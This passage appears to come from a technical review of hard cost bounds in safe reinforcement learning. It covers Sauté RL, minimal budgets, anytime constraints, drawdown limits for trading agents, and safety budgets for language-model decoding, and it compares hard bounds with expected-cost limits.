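In the first task, the agent swings a pendulum up and balances it. Angles around a point 25 degrees from upright have a cost, and holding the pendulum exactly upright has a cost of 0.5 per step, so a budget of 30 allows 60 such steps. With Sauté RL added to PPO, TRPO or SAC, no run exceeded the budget. Some runs exceeded it with CPO and with the Lagrangian versions of the same three algorithms. Sauté RL also kept two model-based algorithms within budget, but with some loss of reward.

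The 500 runs cannot establish the paper's claim that these policies are safe with probability one. Even if all 500 were independent runs of a single policy, they would rule out only violation probabilities above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

The second task is to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by pursuing reward from some starting positions and safety from others. TRPO with Sauté RL performed best overall. When Sootla and colleagues hid z from the agent but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and earned less reward. Hiding z made little difference on the single pendulum, where all runs began near the same position and had similar budgets left at any step.

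They also varied n on the double pendulum, where they normally used 200. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but at 10,000 and 100,000 the number rose again. They attribute this rise to numerical problems, since ordinary rewards in this task are between 0 and 1 per step. In theory n should be as large as possible, but training worked best with a moderate value. Even with n = 0, at least 95% of runs stayed within budget, because a run that goes over loses all its later rewards.

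Because the budget is only the starting value of z, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 exceeded the budget in a few runs when tested at 40 and 80. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably.

The remaining tasks were Reacher, in which a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region, and two Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot (Point or Car) has to go around a hazard to reach a goal. On these tasks, Sootla and colleagues also tried a CVaR constraint with α = 1% to approximate the hard bound. The table gives their results from runs during training.

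| Task and budget | Method | Mean cost | Cost at the 99th percentile | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 10 | TRPO with no constraint | 18.15 | 19.36 | −60.85 |
| | Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 14.85 | −61.15 |
| | CVaR at 1% | 7.81 | 17.41 | −60.91 |
| | Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | −61.35 |
| Point, 20 | TRPO with no constraint | 16.18 | 55.08 | 2.89 |
| | Lagrangian TRPO | 19.21 | 55.05 | 2.96 |
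| | CVaR at 1% | 0.93 | 33.02 | 2.90 |
| | Sauté TRPO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.77 |
| Car, 20 | TRPO with no constraint | 19.88 | 68.02 | 2.96 |
| | Lagrangian TRPO | 16.65 | 64.07 | 2.91 |
| | CVaR at 1% | 1.02 | 39.00 | 2.72 |
| | Sauté TRPO | 0.22 | 0.00 | 2.81 |

Sauté TRPO had the lowest costs on all three tasks and gave up little reward, but some runs still went over budget. On the Car task, at least 99% of runs had no cost, so the mean of 0.22 came from at most 1% of runs, whose costs must have averaged at least about 22. Sootla and colleagues also report a few violations in tests of the finished Safety Gym policies.

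The comparison with Lagrangian TRPO on Point and Car is less informative than it looks. The budget was close to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so limiting the mean had almost no effect. The CVaR results also partly reflect a failure of training. On both tasks, the 99th percentile alone was above 30, so the agents exceeded the CVaR limit of 20 itself.

Sootla and colleagues kept the Safety Gym hazards in fixed positions, although other versions of these tasks place them at random. A random layout might leave the robot no route within budget, and then no policy could satisfy a hard bound.

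### Penalties that grow with the violation

Under Sauté RL, runs with total costs of 26 and 1,000 incur the same penalty per step. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that the agent therefore learns little about how to reduce a violation. They also point to a proof that dynamic programming cannot optimize such all-or-nothing objectives when runs never end and rewards are discounted.

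The UCP algorithm limits the average of max(C − d, 0), the amount by which a run's total cost C exceeds its budget d. This excess is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the probability of going over budget is zero. A limit of zero is therefore equivalent to the hard bound. UCP lets the agent observe its running total and adjusts a multiplier on the excess, as in the Lagrangian method. With a limit of exactly zero, the multiplier could never fall, so UCP allows a small average excess and loses the strict guarantee.

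Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested several variants on a task with a budget of 25, in which a simulated car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They trained each variant five times and ran each policy 1,000 times.

| Constraint | Agent observes running total | Budgets in training | Reward | Mean cost | Runs over budget | Mean cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | No | 25 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
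| Mean cost | Yes | 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Mean excess | Yes | 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean excess | Yes | 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Letting the agent observe its running total didn't reduce violations when the constraint was on mean cost, because the agent can meet that constraint without keeping every run within budget. Constraining the mean excess over the budget instead cut violations from 32.6% to 0.7% and lowered the reward by about a fifth. Training on many budgets recovered some of the reward but raised violations to 9.4%.

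The wireless-transmitter algorithm of Yu and colleagues also replaces Sauté's infinite penalty with one that grows. The penalty for each further unit of violation rises with the accumulated violation until it reaches a fixed maximum. This keeps rewards bounded, which is a condition of their proof about long-run averages.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use Sauté's remaining budget to steer language models in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Each piece of text the model adds is an action, and a separate model scores the harm in the unfinished answer. The system compares possible continuations and avoids those that would use up the budget. Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy under an infinite penalty is safe with probability one, but their working system uses a finite penalty and compares only a limited number of continuations. Its answers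 were safe 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety.

### Violations during training

Sauté RL does not prevent an agent from exceeding the budget during training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla and colleagues try to reduce these violations with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the target. One version uses a feedback controller that raises the budget when costs are well below the current budget and lowers it when they are above. Another learns by trial and error when to raise or lower the budget.

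On the pendulum, both versions had far fewer violations during training than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. Both still had a burst of violations at the start, which a stricter initial budget reduced but did not eliminate. The authors see no way to avoid these early violations without further assumptions, because an agent that begins with no knowledge of its environment has to discover which actions are harmful. McMahan and Zhu likewise list learning without any violations as an open problem.

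### The smallest budget that keeps an action safe

If engineers know which transitions are possible, they can find the safe actions before looking for a good policy. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget of an action in a given state as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of staying within budget. A policy satisfies the hard bound exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget.

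The minimal budget, k, satisfies a recursion:

k(s, a) = maximum over possible next states s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + minimum over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

Here damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the move can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The recursion takes a maximum to allow for the worst chance outcome, and a minimum because the agent can choose its next action. It uses only which next states are possible, not their probabilities.

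Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a depot and has these actions:

- At the start, the gravel road always causes one unit of damage and leads to the depot.
- At the start, the shortcut causes no damage, but it may lead to a patch of ice instead of the depot.
- On the ice, sliding causes one unit of damage and leaves the robot in a ditch.
- On the ice, turning either leads to the depot without damage or causes one unit of damage and leaves the robot where it was.
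- In the ditch, climbing out causes one unit of damage and leads to the depot.

To find the minimal budgets, one starts with every budget at zero and repeatedly applies the recursion to the values from the previous round.

| Action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Slide | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
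| Climb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sliding needs a budget of 2, one for the slide and one for the climb. Turning needs 3, because a failed turn uses one unit and leaves the robot on the ice, where it needs 2 more. The shortcut needs 2, because it may leave the robot on the ice, and sliding off needs a smaller budget than turning. With a budget of 0, no action at the start is safe. With a budget of 1, the robot has to take the gravel road. With a budget of 2, it may use the shortcut, but it must slide if it ends up on the ice.

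Starting from zero matters because the recursion has other solutions. For example, adding 1 to every value in the last column and to the depot's value of zero gives another one. Castellano and colleagues prove that the process converges to the true minimal budgets if it starts from zero.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar idea for agents that learn from recorded data. For each remaining budget, the method identifies the states from which the agent can stay safe and the actions that keep it safe there.

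### Reducing an anytime constraint to an ordinary problem

Castellano and colleagues count damage in whole units, at most one per step. McMahan and Zhu allow costs of any size, including negative ones, and several budgets at once, such as one for fuel and one for damage. They use three stages to turn a problem with anytime constraints, which limit the running total at every step, into an ordinary problem without constraints.

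1. Begin with the initial state and a running total of zero.
2. For each state and total reached so far, keep only the actions whose next cost cannot push the total over budget. Add every combination of state and total to which those actions can lead, and repeat until the last step of the run.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected reward over these combinations, using any standard method.

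The check in step 2 looks only one step ahead. With a budget of 1, it lets the delivery robot take the shortcut, which causes no damage by itself. But the robot could then land on the ice, slide into the ditch and have no permitted action left. Step 3 gives such a dead end a value of minus infinity, and therefore also any plan that might lead there, so the robot takes the gravel road. If every state has a null action, dead ends cannot occur and the one-step check is enough.

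McMahan and Zhu prove that this procedure finds the best policy. The time it takes depends on how many different running totals can occur. If each step costs 0 or 1 and the budget is 25, at most 26 totals are possible. If the costs are arbitrary decimals, each step can double the number of totals, which gives up to 32,768 after 15 steps. The exact method took about a minute on a problem of that length.

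### Why the best policy can be hard to find

The exact method can be slow because the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. In the knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Suppose an agent sees one item at each step and either takes it or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost and the bag's limit is the budget. The best policy is then the best way to pack the bag.

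To choose well, the agent has to consider all the items together. For example, with a weight limit of 10, it might be offered an item that weighs 6 and is worth 7, followed by two that each weigh 5 and are worth 5. The first item has the most value for its weight, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, so the agent earns 7. Skipping it and taking the other two earns 10. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the best policy under an anytime constraint, even with one state, two actions and no randomness in the environment. Allowing randomized policies doesn't make the problem easier, because under an anytime constraint they can't earn more than deterministic ones.

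With two budgets, even finding a safe policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show this using the NP-hard problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent charges the next number to one of two budgets, each equal to half the total. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, each budget is 5, and the agent can charge 3 and 2 to one and the rest to the other. Any policy that stays within both budgets solves the problem, because the two charges add up to the total and so each must be exactly half.

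Accepting a near-optimal solution, a common way of dealing with hard problems, does not help here because finding any safe policy is already hard. Even an algorithm that guaranteed only 1% of the best possible reward would have to find a safe policy. Expected-cost constraints avoid this difficulty because a linear program can handle several of them at once.

### Sudden drops in achievable reward

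A tiny change in a cost or a budget can also eliminate most of the reward. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take one action, which has a reward of 100 and a cost of 25. With a budget of 25, it earns 100. With a budget of 24.99, or a cost of 25.01, it can't take the action and earns nothing. Under an expected-cost limit of 24.99, it could take the original action with probability 99.96% and earn 99.96 on average.

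McMahan and Zhu point out that linear programming and other methods that rely on smooth changes fail for anytime constraints. An engineer who overestimates a cost by even 0.01 may conclude that the budget allows nothing useful, and one who underestimates it by the same amount may approve an action that exceeds the budget.

### Allowing slight overspending

McMahan and Zhu's remedy lets the agent exceed the budget by a small amount, ε. The agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps, and keeps the rounded total within budget. With a budget of 25, 100 steps and ε = 1, it rounds down to multiples of 0.01. Rounding removes less than 0.01 from each step's cost, so the true total stays below 26. If costs are never negative, there are at most 2,501 possible rounded totals, however many true totals there are.

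Every policy that stays within the original budget also does so after costs are rounded down, so the agent earns at least as much as the best policy that never overspends. The method runs in polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the largest possible cost is not too large. If spending must never exceed d, one can run the method with a budget of d − ε, but the agent is then guaranteed only the best reward for that smaller budget. In the example with a reward of 100, reducing the budget from 25 to 24.99 would lower the guarantee to zero.

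McMahan and Zhu tested both versions on random knapsack problems, with ε set to 10% of the budget. Over 10 to 50 steps, the strict version earned almost as much as the one that could overspend, even in the trials where they differed most. These problems contain many items of random size, so losing a little of the budget usually means swapping one item for a slightly worse one. The version that could overspend solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

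## Applying a drawdown limit to a learning agent

The investor's cushion and the agent's remaining budget are both numbers carried from one step to the next, and as losses reduce them, fewer actions are permitted. An engineer could therefore give a learning agent a drawdown limit by letting it observe its cushion, much as Sauté RL lets an agent observe its remaining budget. However, the two numbers respond differently to success, and drawdown limits rely on features of investing that many other tasks lack.

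### The cushion and the remaining budget

The table shows an account that starts at 100 under three limits, applied separately: the sum of losses may not exceed 20, the value may not fall below 80, and the drawdown may not exceed 20%. A negative number means the limit has been breached.

| Event | Value | Left of the loss budget | Cushion above the fixed floor | Cushion under the drawdown limit |
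|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain of 50 | 150 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Loss of 15 | 135 | 5 | 55 | 15 |
| Gain of 15 | 150 | 5 | 70 | 30 |
| Loss of 15 | 135 | −10 | 55 | 15 |
| Loss of 25 | 110 | −35 | 30 | −10 |

Gains do not replenish the loss budget, so it forbids the second loss of 15 even though the account has already made up for the first. The drawdown limit allows that loss but forbids the last one, which would lose too much of the earlier gain. The fixed floor allows all the losses.

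To apply a drawdown limit, the agent must keep a second variable in memory, its running peak. Under a 20% limit, an agent with a value of 135 has a cushion of 15 if its peak was 150, but 27 if 135 is itself the peak. Hsieh therefore tracks both the value and its running peak. Duong and Huynh (2026) make the same point about trading agents in *PPO-HRAP*, where the agent observes its current drawdown along with its holdings.

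If the value can never rise, its peak is always the starting value, so a drawdown limit is the same as a fixed loss budget. This is the case in most of safe reinforcement learning, where costs are never negative and later actions cannot cancel them. A drawdown limit differs from a budget only when the agent can make gains that it could later lose.

### Where the investment analogy fails

Hsieh's safety test looks only one period ahead, which is enough because an investor can always move entirely into cash in the next period, whatever cushion is left. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) gives a definition that also works without a cash option. It counts an action as safe only if some policy can then satisfy the constraints at every later time. Under this definition, some states have no safe action.

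A car can still have its whole loss budget when braking can no longer prevent a crash. Suppose it brakes at 5 metres per second squared and there is an obstacle 50 metres ahead. From 20 metres per second it stops in 40 metres, but from 25 it needs 62.5 metres and hits the obstacle. A useful limit therefore has to restrict the car's speed earlier. Minimal budgets do this when engineers can list all the states and transitions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles continuous motion with backup control barrier functions, which permit an action only if a fallback manoeuvre would still keep the system safe afterwards. The fallback serves the same purpose as cash in a portfolio, but someone has to design it. The paper also assumes that each action has a single, known result.

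A drawdown limit applies to one quantity, wealth, but an agent can do several kinds of harm. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a shared loss budget for groups of language-model agents that spend money, change software or delete data. In finance, the amount an action deducts from the budget is a single number, but it can be a list of numbers when money, lost data, service outages and legal exposure have no common unit. Each kind of harm then needs its own budget, and with two budgets even finding a safe policy can be NP-hard, as shown in the previous section.

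Combining everything into one "value" avoids that difficulty but lets gains offset harms. If a delivery company subtracted the cost of injuries its robots caused from their earnings, a profitable month would leave room for more injuries. With a percentage limit, the permitted loss would double each time the peak doubled. Unmeasured harms would not affect the cushion.

Investors can also scale their trades. With a cushion of 10, an investor can make two thirds of a trade that could lose 15. A robot can't scale down a jump across a gap in the same way. If every useful action could lose 15, the robot is locked in at a cushion of 10, well before the cushion reaches zero. As with other hard bounds, randomizing doesn't help.

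### Choosing a value, a peak and a floor

Outside finance, a drawdown limit needs a quantity that can rise, that the agent can measure at every step, and whose gains are worth protecting. A factory's hourly output might qualify. An agent that adjusts the machines could be required to keep output within 20% of the best level so far. Its null action could be to return to the last good settings, provided that a bad adjustment does no lasting damage.

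Measurement errors are a problem because the peak stays at the highest reading ever recorded. If true output is 100 and a faulty sensor reads 130 once, the floor jumps to 104, and the agent appears to be in breach although the factory has lost nothing. Temporary gains cause the same problem. If a rush order lifts output to 130 for a day, the return to the normal 100 counts as a violation.

A fixed floor is better than a drawdown limit when a particular level matters in itself. A robot that needs 15% of its battery to get home should keep a 15% reserve. A 20% drawdown limit would stop it from letting the battery fall below 80% after every full charge. A fixed floor also doesn't reduce an investor's long-run growth rate, so it suits an agent that has to take risks to grow.

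A fixed floor does not protect gains. Duong and Huynh tested constant-proportion portfolio insurance with a floor at 80% of initial wealth on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index of large US companies. From 2020 to 2022, the strategy lost only 0.7% overall, but its maximum drawdown was 36%, so an investor who joined at the peak would have lost 36% by the low point. If an account that started at 100 fell by that much and stayed above 80, it must first have risen to at least 125.

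### Penalizing drawdown in the reward

Engineers can try to impose a drawdown limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the drawdown grows. This reward shaping needs no change to the learning algorithm, but its results in trading have been erratic.

In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) trained an agent to trade 30 Nasdaq-100 shares with a penalty proportional to the square of the drawdown. From 2019 to 2023, its maximum drawdown was 42.5%, compared with 36.7% for simply holding all 30 shares. It also earned less, 190% compared with 244%. The penalty was large enough to matter, since under their formula a 1% drawdown subtracts ten times as much reward at each step as a gain of 1% of initial wealth adds. But the agent observes only cash, prices, holdings, technical indicators and news scores, not the portfolio's peak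 value. It therefore can't adjust its trades to its drawdown, which may explain part of the result.

Duong and Huynh's agent does observe its drawdown. Its reward penalizes increases in drawdown, more heavily when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, is high. On SPY, its maximum drawdown from 2020 to 2022 was 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for buying and holding the fund. However, the learned policy determines only 40% of each position. A fixed rule determines the other 60%, and it cuts the holding when prices trend down or the VIX is high. That rule probably accounts for most of the reduction in drawdown, because the penalty for a fall from the peak is at most about an eighth of the loss itself.

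They also tested a drawdown penalty without the rule. In the main test, that agent had a maximum drawdown of 9.5% and a return of 5.9%. Over five random seeds, its maximum drawdown averaged 35.5%, slightly worse than buying and holding. The five seeds include the one used in the main test, but the reported standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points is far too small if one of the five values is 9.5%. The two results therefore can't describe the same runs, and neither is good evidence of what the penalty achieves.

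*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) points out a more basic weakness of using a penalty as a limit. The penalty can change the average policy learned over years of data without rejecting a specific unsafe trade on a given day. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) similarly relies on training. It adds a loss term for unsafe portfolios and deploys the policy with no layer to correct its actions, so any unsafe trade the policy still proposes goes straight to the market.

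### Checking actions before the agent takes them

An action filter compares the possible loss from each proposed action with the limit and replaces the action if that loss is too large. It can prevent a breach because it acts before the loss occurs. By Hsieh's theorem, it does so only if its forecast covers the worst possible loss. Filters for trading agents often forecast a less severe loss than that.

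Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a control barrier function to measure the distance to the drawdown limit, calculated as the limit minus the current drawdown. A three-step filter runs before each trade.

1. It forecasts each share's next return as the mean of its last 20 daily returns minus one standard deviation.
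2. It calculates the drawdown that would follow and checks that the distance to the limit shrinks by no more than 10%.
3. If the trade fails the check, the filter substitutes the closest trade that passes.

If returns followed a normal distribution, they would fall below this forecast on about 16% of days, or 40 trading days a year. Suppose the limit is 20%, the peak was 100 and wealth is now 81. If a share has a mean return of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the filter allows a forecast loss of 0.1, and so a holding worth 10. A 15% fall in the share would then cost 1.5 and take wealth to 79.5, below the floor of 80. If the share's mean return exceeds its standard deviation because it has been rising steadily, the forecast is a gain, and the filter doesn't limit the holding. The agent can also trade only a limited number of shares a day, so it may be unable to sell quickly enough.

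On 30 US shares, from January 2024 to September 2025, the filter still reduced the maximum drawdown from 25.9% to 18.0%, with about the same total return. On Taiwanese shares, however, the filtered agent's maximum drawdown averaged 28.4%, while a standard PPO agent with no filter had a smaller drawdown of 26.5%. Orra and colleagues tried limits between 5% and 20% in their US tests, so the filtered agent's average drawdown in Taiwan would have exceeded even the highest of them.

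Zarei and colleagues calculate the worst case only over a restricted set of outcomes. In their system, a language model scores the day's news for signs of financial stress, and the scores shape a set of possible next-day returns for nine US sector funds. A filter then finds the agent's largest possible loss within that set if it held its proposed portfolio. If this loss exceeds the day's loss budget, the filter switches to the nearest acceptable portfolio. In tests from 2019 to 2023, an agent without the filter exceeded the budget on 4.05% of days. With the filter, it never did, but its annual return fell from 12.7% to 11.7%.

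This is a record of compliance with the forecast, since a day counts as a violation when the calculated loss exceeds the budget, whatever the market then does. The system sizes the set to contain about 90% of recent outcomes under similar news, so actual returns fall outside it on roughly one day in ten, though not always in a harmful direction. The system also always sets the budget high enough to allow the previous day's portfolio, and if no portfolio satisfies all the limits, it raises the budget, up to double if necessary. The budget resets each day, so losses can accumulate. Twelve consecutive daily losses of 2% would produce a drawdown of 21.5% without any single day looking extreme.

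*Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) adds a slack variable to its safety filter so that the agent can break the safety condition, at a heavy penalty, when no action satisfies it. The agent is guaranteed to stay in the safe set only while the slack is zero.

### Stopping after a loss

A stop rule, or circuit breaker, halts the agent once its losses reach a threshold. Mohammadi compared a stop rule with a filter in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates a total loss of $250,000. A jump in a supplier's prices then prompts all the agents to buy at once.

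Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and the total loss averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the circuit breaker, the loss ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker observed losses instantly and at 2.2 times when it observed them 50 steps late. A shared budget that charged for each order in advance kept the loss within the limit in all 300 runs by refusing 86% of the purchases in the burst.

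Even this budget charges less than the worst-case loss. Each order is charged at 52% of its value, the 95th percentile of the loss left after refunds and other recovery. The average loss is 25%, so the charges more than cover the losses across many independent orders. If a common cause made every order unrecoverable, the total loss could reach about 1.9 times the limit (1/0.52). Mohammadi states that the guarantee covers the charges recorded in the ledger, and that actual losses can exceed them if the prices are out of date or ignore correlations.

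A stop rule can respect a limit if it triggers early enough. If an investor puts all her wealth in an asset that can fall by up to 10% in a day, she has to sell at a drawdown of 11.1% to be sure of staying within a 20% limit, because 88.9 × 0.9 = 80. That threshold depends on a forecast of the worst possible daily loss, so the rule has become a crude filter.

*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) combines a circuit breaker with reward shaping. A language model scans financial news for warnings of a crash, the reward penalizes dangerous holdings, and the circuit breaker forces the agent to sell. Forced selling helps only if it happens before most of the fall. On Nasdaq shares, these measures reduced the maximum drawdown only slightly, from 58.4% to 56.1%.

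### Safety budgets for language models

Language models can usually refuse a request or end an answer, which gives them a null action that cars lack. But they can't take back harmful text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a harmful response as harmful no matter which tokens (pieces of words) follow it. Harm can then only accumulate, so a fixed budget is the natural limit, and measuring losses from a running peak would add nothing.

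Ji and colleagues limit the total harm score of each answer to 10. Their proof of almost-sure safety assumes that the scores are never negative and that an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists under an infinite penalty. The second assumption requires a way of answering that never exceeds the limit. The proof covers only the scores, so harmful text that the scoring model rates as harmless can pass without violating the theorem. The reported safety rates are likewise the shares of answers whose scores stayed within the limit. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work.

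They also found that tracking the budget didn't help methods that choose one token at a time, because the remaining budget doesn't affect those methods until it runs out, and then it is too late to recover. Their own system compares longer continuations and can use a small network to predict whether the budget will last to the end of the answer.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier instead of a running budget to penalize harm when choosing among answers. The multiplier is estimated once, on a small set of calibration examples. As with the fixed penalties discussed earlier, enough helpfulness can outweigh an answer's harm score.

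An exact guarantee is possible when the cost is a simple count. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a method for generating output that must follow a strict format and fit within a token limit. For each position in the format, the method calculates the fewest tokens needed to reach a valid ending, then blocks any token that would leave too little room for one. With four tokens left, for example, it blocks a token that would require four more after it. If a valid ending fits within the limit at the start, every output is valid, whichever model produces it. The calculation resembles the one for minimal budgets, and it needs no forecast because each token's cost is known in advance.

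*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget to reduce copying of protected text. It combines a capable model that may have memorized such text with a weaker "safe" model trained only on openly licensed material. The budget K limits how far the combined model's probabilities may depart from those of the safe model. Each token adds to the allowance, and unused allowance carries over. If each token adds 0.5 and the first two use 0.1 each, the third may use up to 1.3. A prompt that resembles memorized text reduces the allowance from the start.

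The main version limits an average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the mean logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the safe model would produce a certain passage with probability 10⁻³⁰, a limit of K = 10 alone would still let the combined model produce it about 15% of the time. He and colleagues also prove a version that limits the largest ratio, so that no text can be more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the safe model. Under this version, the same passage has a probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Both guarantees are relative to the safe model, so if that model often reproduces a protected passage, the combined model may do so too.

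## When a hard bound protects better than an expected-cost penalty

In the maze where McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC, the hard bound and the expected-cost penalty lead to different routes. The short route passes a square where a guard may be standing. This route costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if the guard is there. The long route always costs 4, and the budget is 5.

If the guard is there with probability 0.1, the short route has a mean cost of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. It has a higher reward and a lower mean cost than the long route, so no penalty on expected cost, however large, makes an agent take the long route. A hard bound of 5 does, because the short route can have a cost of 20. In the experiment, Lagrangian SAC, which limits the mean cost, learned to take the short route with all ten random seeds.

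The case for preferring the hard bound rests on four premises:

1. Harm beyond the bound cannot be undone or offset.
2. The runs are too few, or too closely correlated, to average out.
3. The designer knows the largest possible loss of each action.
4. The agent always has a safe way to continue.

If harm is permanent and runs are few, a single breach can decide the outcome even when the average cost is low. If the designer knows the worst losses and the agent always has a safe action left, the agent can avoid that breach with certainty. The argument for a hard bound is strong when all four premises hold, but each fails in some realistic cases.

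### Harm that cannot be undone

If the guard only charges a fine, the operator can pay it out of the savings from other trips. The fine is a known expense, like fuel, so a penalty equal to it is the right rule. With a guard probability of 0.1, a hard bound of 5 would make the operator pay more on average and earn less. The same goes for harm that is easy to repair, such as when an agent deletes files and a technician restores them from a backup with ten minutes of work.

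*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations while an agent learns. The ordinary measure lets an episode below the budget cancel one above it, while the "hard" measure counts only the excesses. If the budget is 25 and two episodes have expected costs of 45 and 5, the ordinary total is 0 and the hard total is 20. The hard measure suits harm that later good behaviour cannot repair. But it still uses the expected cost of each episode's policy, so a policy that costs 1,000 in one run out of 40 and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 25 and adds nothing to the total.

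### Few runs, or runs that fail together

Over 10,000 independent trips through the maze, the short route would cost about 38,000 in total and the long route exactly 40,000. If the costs simply add up, the mean limit leads to the better choice, and the hard bound results in higher cost and lower reward.

This averaging fails when there is only one trip, or when the guard is present on either every trip or none, as with the shared software fault described earlier.

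Running more trips also doesn't undo permanent harm. If meeting the guard means an injury, 10,000 independent trips by the short route cause about 1,000 injuries. Averaging over many trips makes the total more predictable but doesn't reduce it. An expected-cost limit suits an overseer who accepts some injuries and wants to reduce the total. If no injury is acceptable, a hard bound is more suitable.

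### A known largest loss

The hard bound rules out the short route only because the designer knows that a guard could be there and would cause a loss of 20. A designer who left the guard out of the model would approve that route.

Some models have no largest loss. Suppose a drone hovering beside a wall has a Gaussian position error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A Gaussian has no maximum, so a collision is possible at every distance, and a hard bound would forbid the drone to hover near any wall. A chance constraint is still usable, because at 48 cm, or 4.8 standard deviations, the probability of touching the wall at a given moment is below one in a million. Real gusts of wind have a maximum strength, but if nobody knows it, a hard bound has to rely on a guess.

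### A safe way to continue

Keswani and colleagues tested their algorithm, SL-SAC, in a driving simulator that builds roads at random from straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts. Each collision or departure from the road added 1 to a run's cost, and the limit on the mean cost per run was 0.1. Every method ended above the limit, which they attribute to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

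If other cars can hit the agent whatever it does, no policy satisfies a hard bound of zero collisions. A driver who crashes once in a thousand trips and one who crashes every day both violate the bound, so it can't be used to rank them. A limit on the mean cost or on the probability of a crash still favours the safer driver. SL-SAC settled at a lower average cost than the other methods.

Power cuts create a similar problem in another test by McCarthy and colleagues, in which an agent keeps a building at a comfortable temperature for a month. The agent cannot prevent a power cut. It can only store electricity beforehand, and a long enough cut would drain any battery. A limit on CVaR works better here than a hard bound because it encourages the agent to prepare without requiring it to keep losses under the limit every time. With a budget of 720 and α = 0.05, ORAC's worst months had an average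 cost of 703, compared with 861 for Lagrangian SAC. The tradeoff was a much worse score on electricity demand, −1,299 compared with −606.

### Infinite weight on unlikely breaches

One objection is that a hard bound gives every possible breach infinite weight, however unlikely. If the guard appeared on only one trip in a million, the short route would have a mean cost of 2.000018, but the bound would still make the agent accept a guaranteed cost of 4. Outside a simulator, the bound may forbid every useful action. For example, a lorry could hit a delivery robot on any street, so the robot could not make any deliveries.

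A designer can leave extremely unlikely events out of the support. If the omitted events have a combined probability of one in a billion per step, a run of 1,000 steps has at most a one-in-a-million chance of including one. But the hard bound is then a chance constraint with δ equal to one in a million, and the designer should describe it that way.

A hard bound is easier to justify when the designer can cap the loss directly. An agent that pays with a prepaid card holding $500 cannot spend more than $500, and nobody needs to estimate the probability of a bad purchase. The case for hard bounds is therefore stronger for resources that the designer hands out than for robots in public places.

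### A steep penalty on breaches

A second objection is that a large enough penalty could do the same work. A price per unit of expected cost cannot do it in the maze, but a penalty n for each run that exceeds the budget can. Let R be the best expected reward of any policy, R_safe the best expected reward of a policy that never exceeds the budget, and p the smallest breach probability among the policies that sometimes do. A policy that risks a breach scores at most R − n × p, so the best safe policy wins whenever

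n > (R − R_safe) / p.

If the problem has finitely many states, actions and steps, and the agent observes its running total, the agent needs to consider only finitely many deterministic policies. Then p is above zero and a suitable n exists, so the objection is correct in theory.

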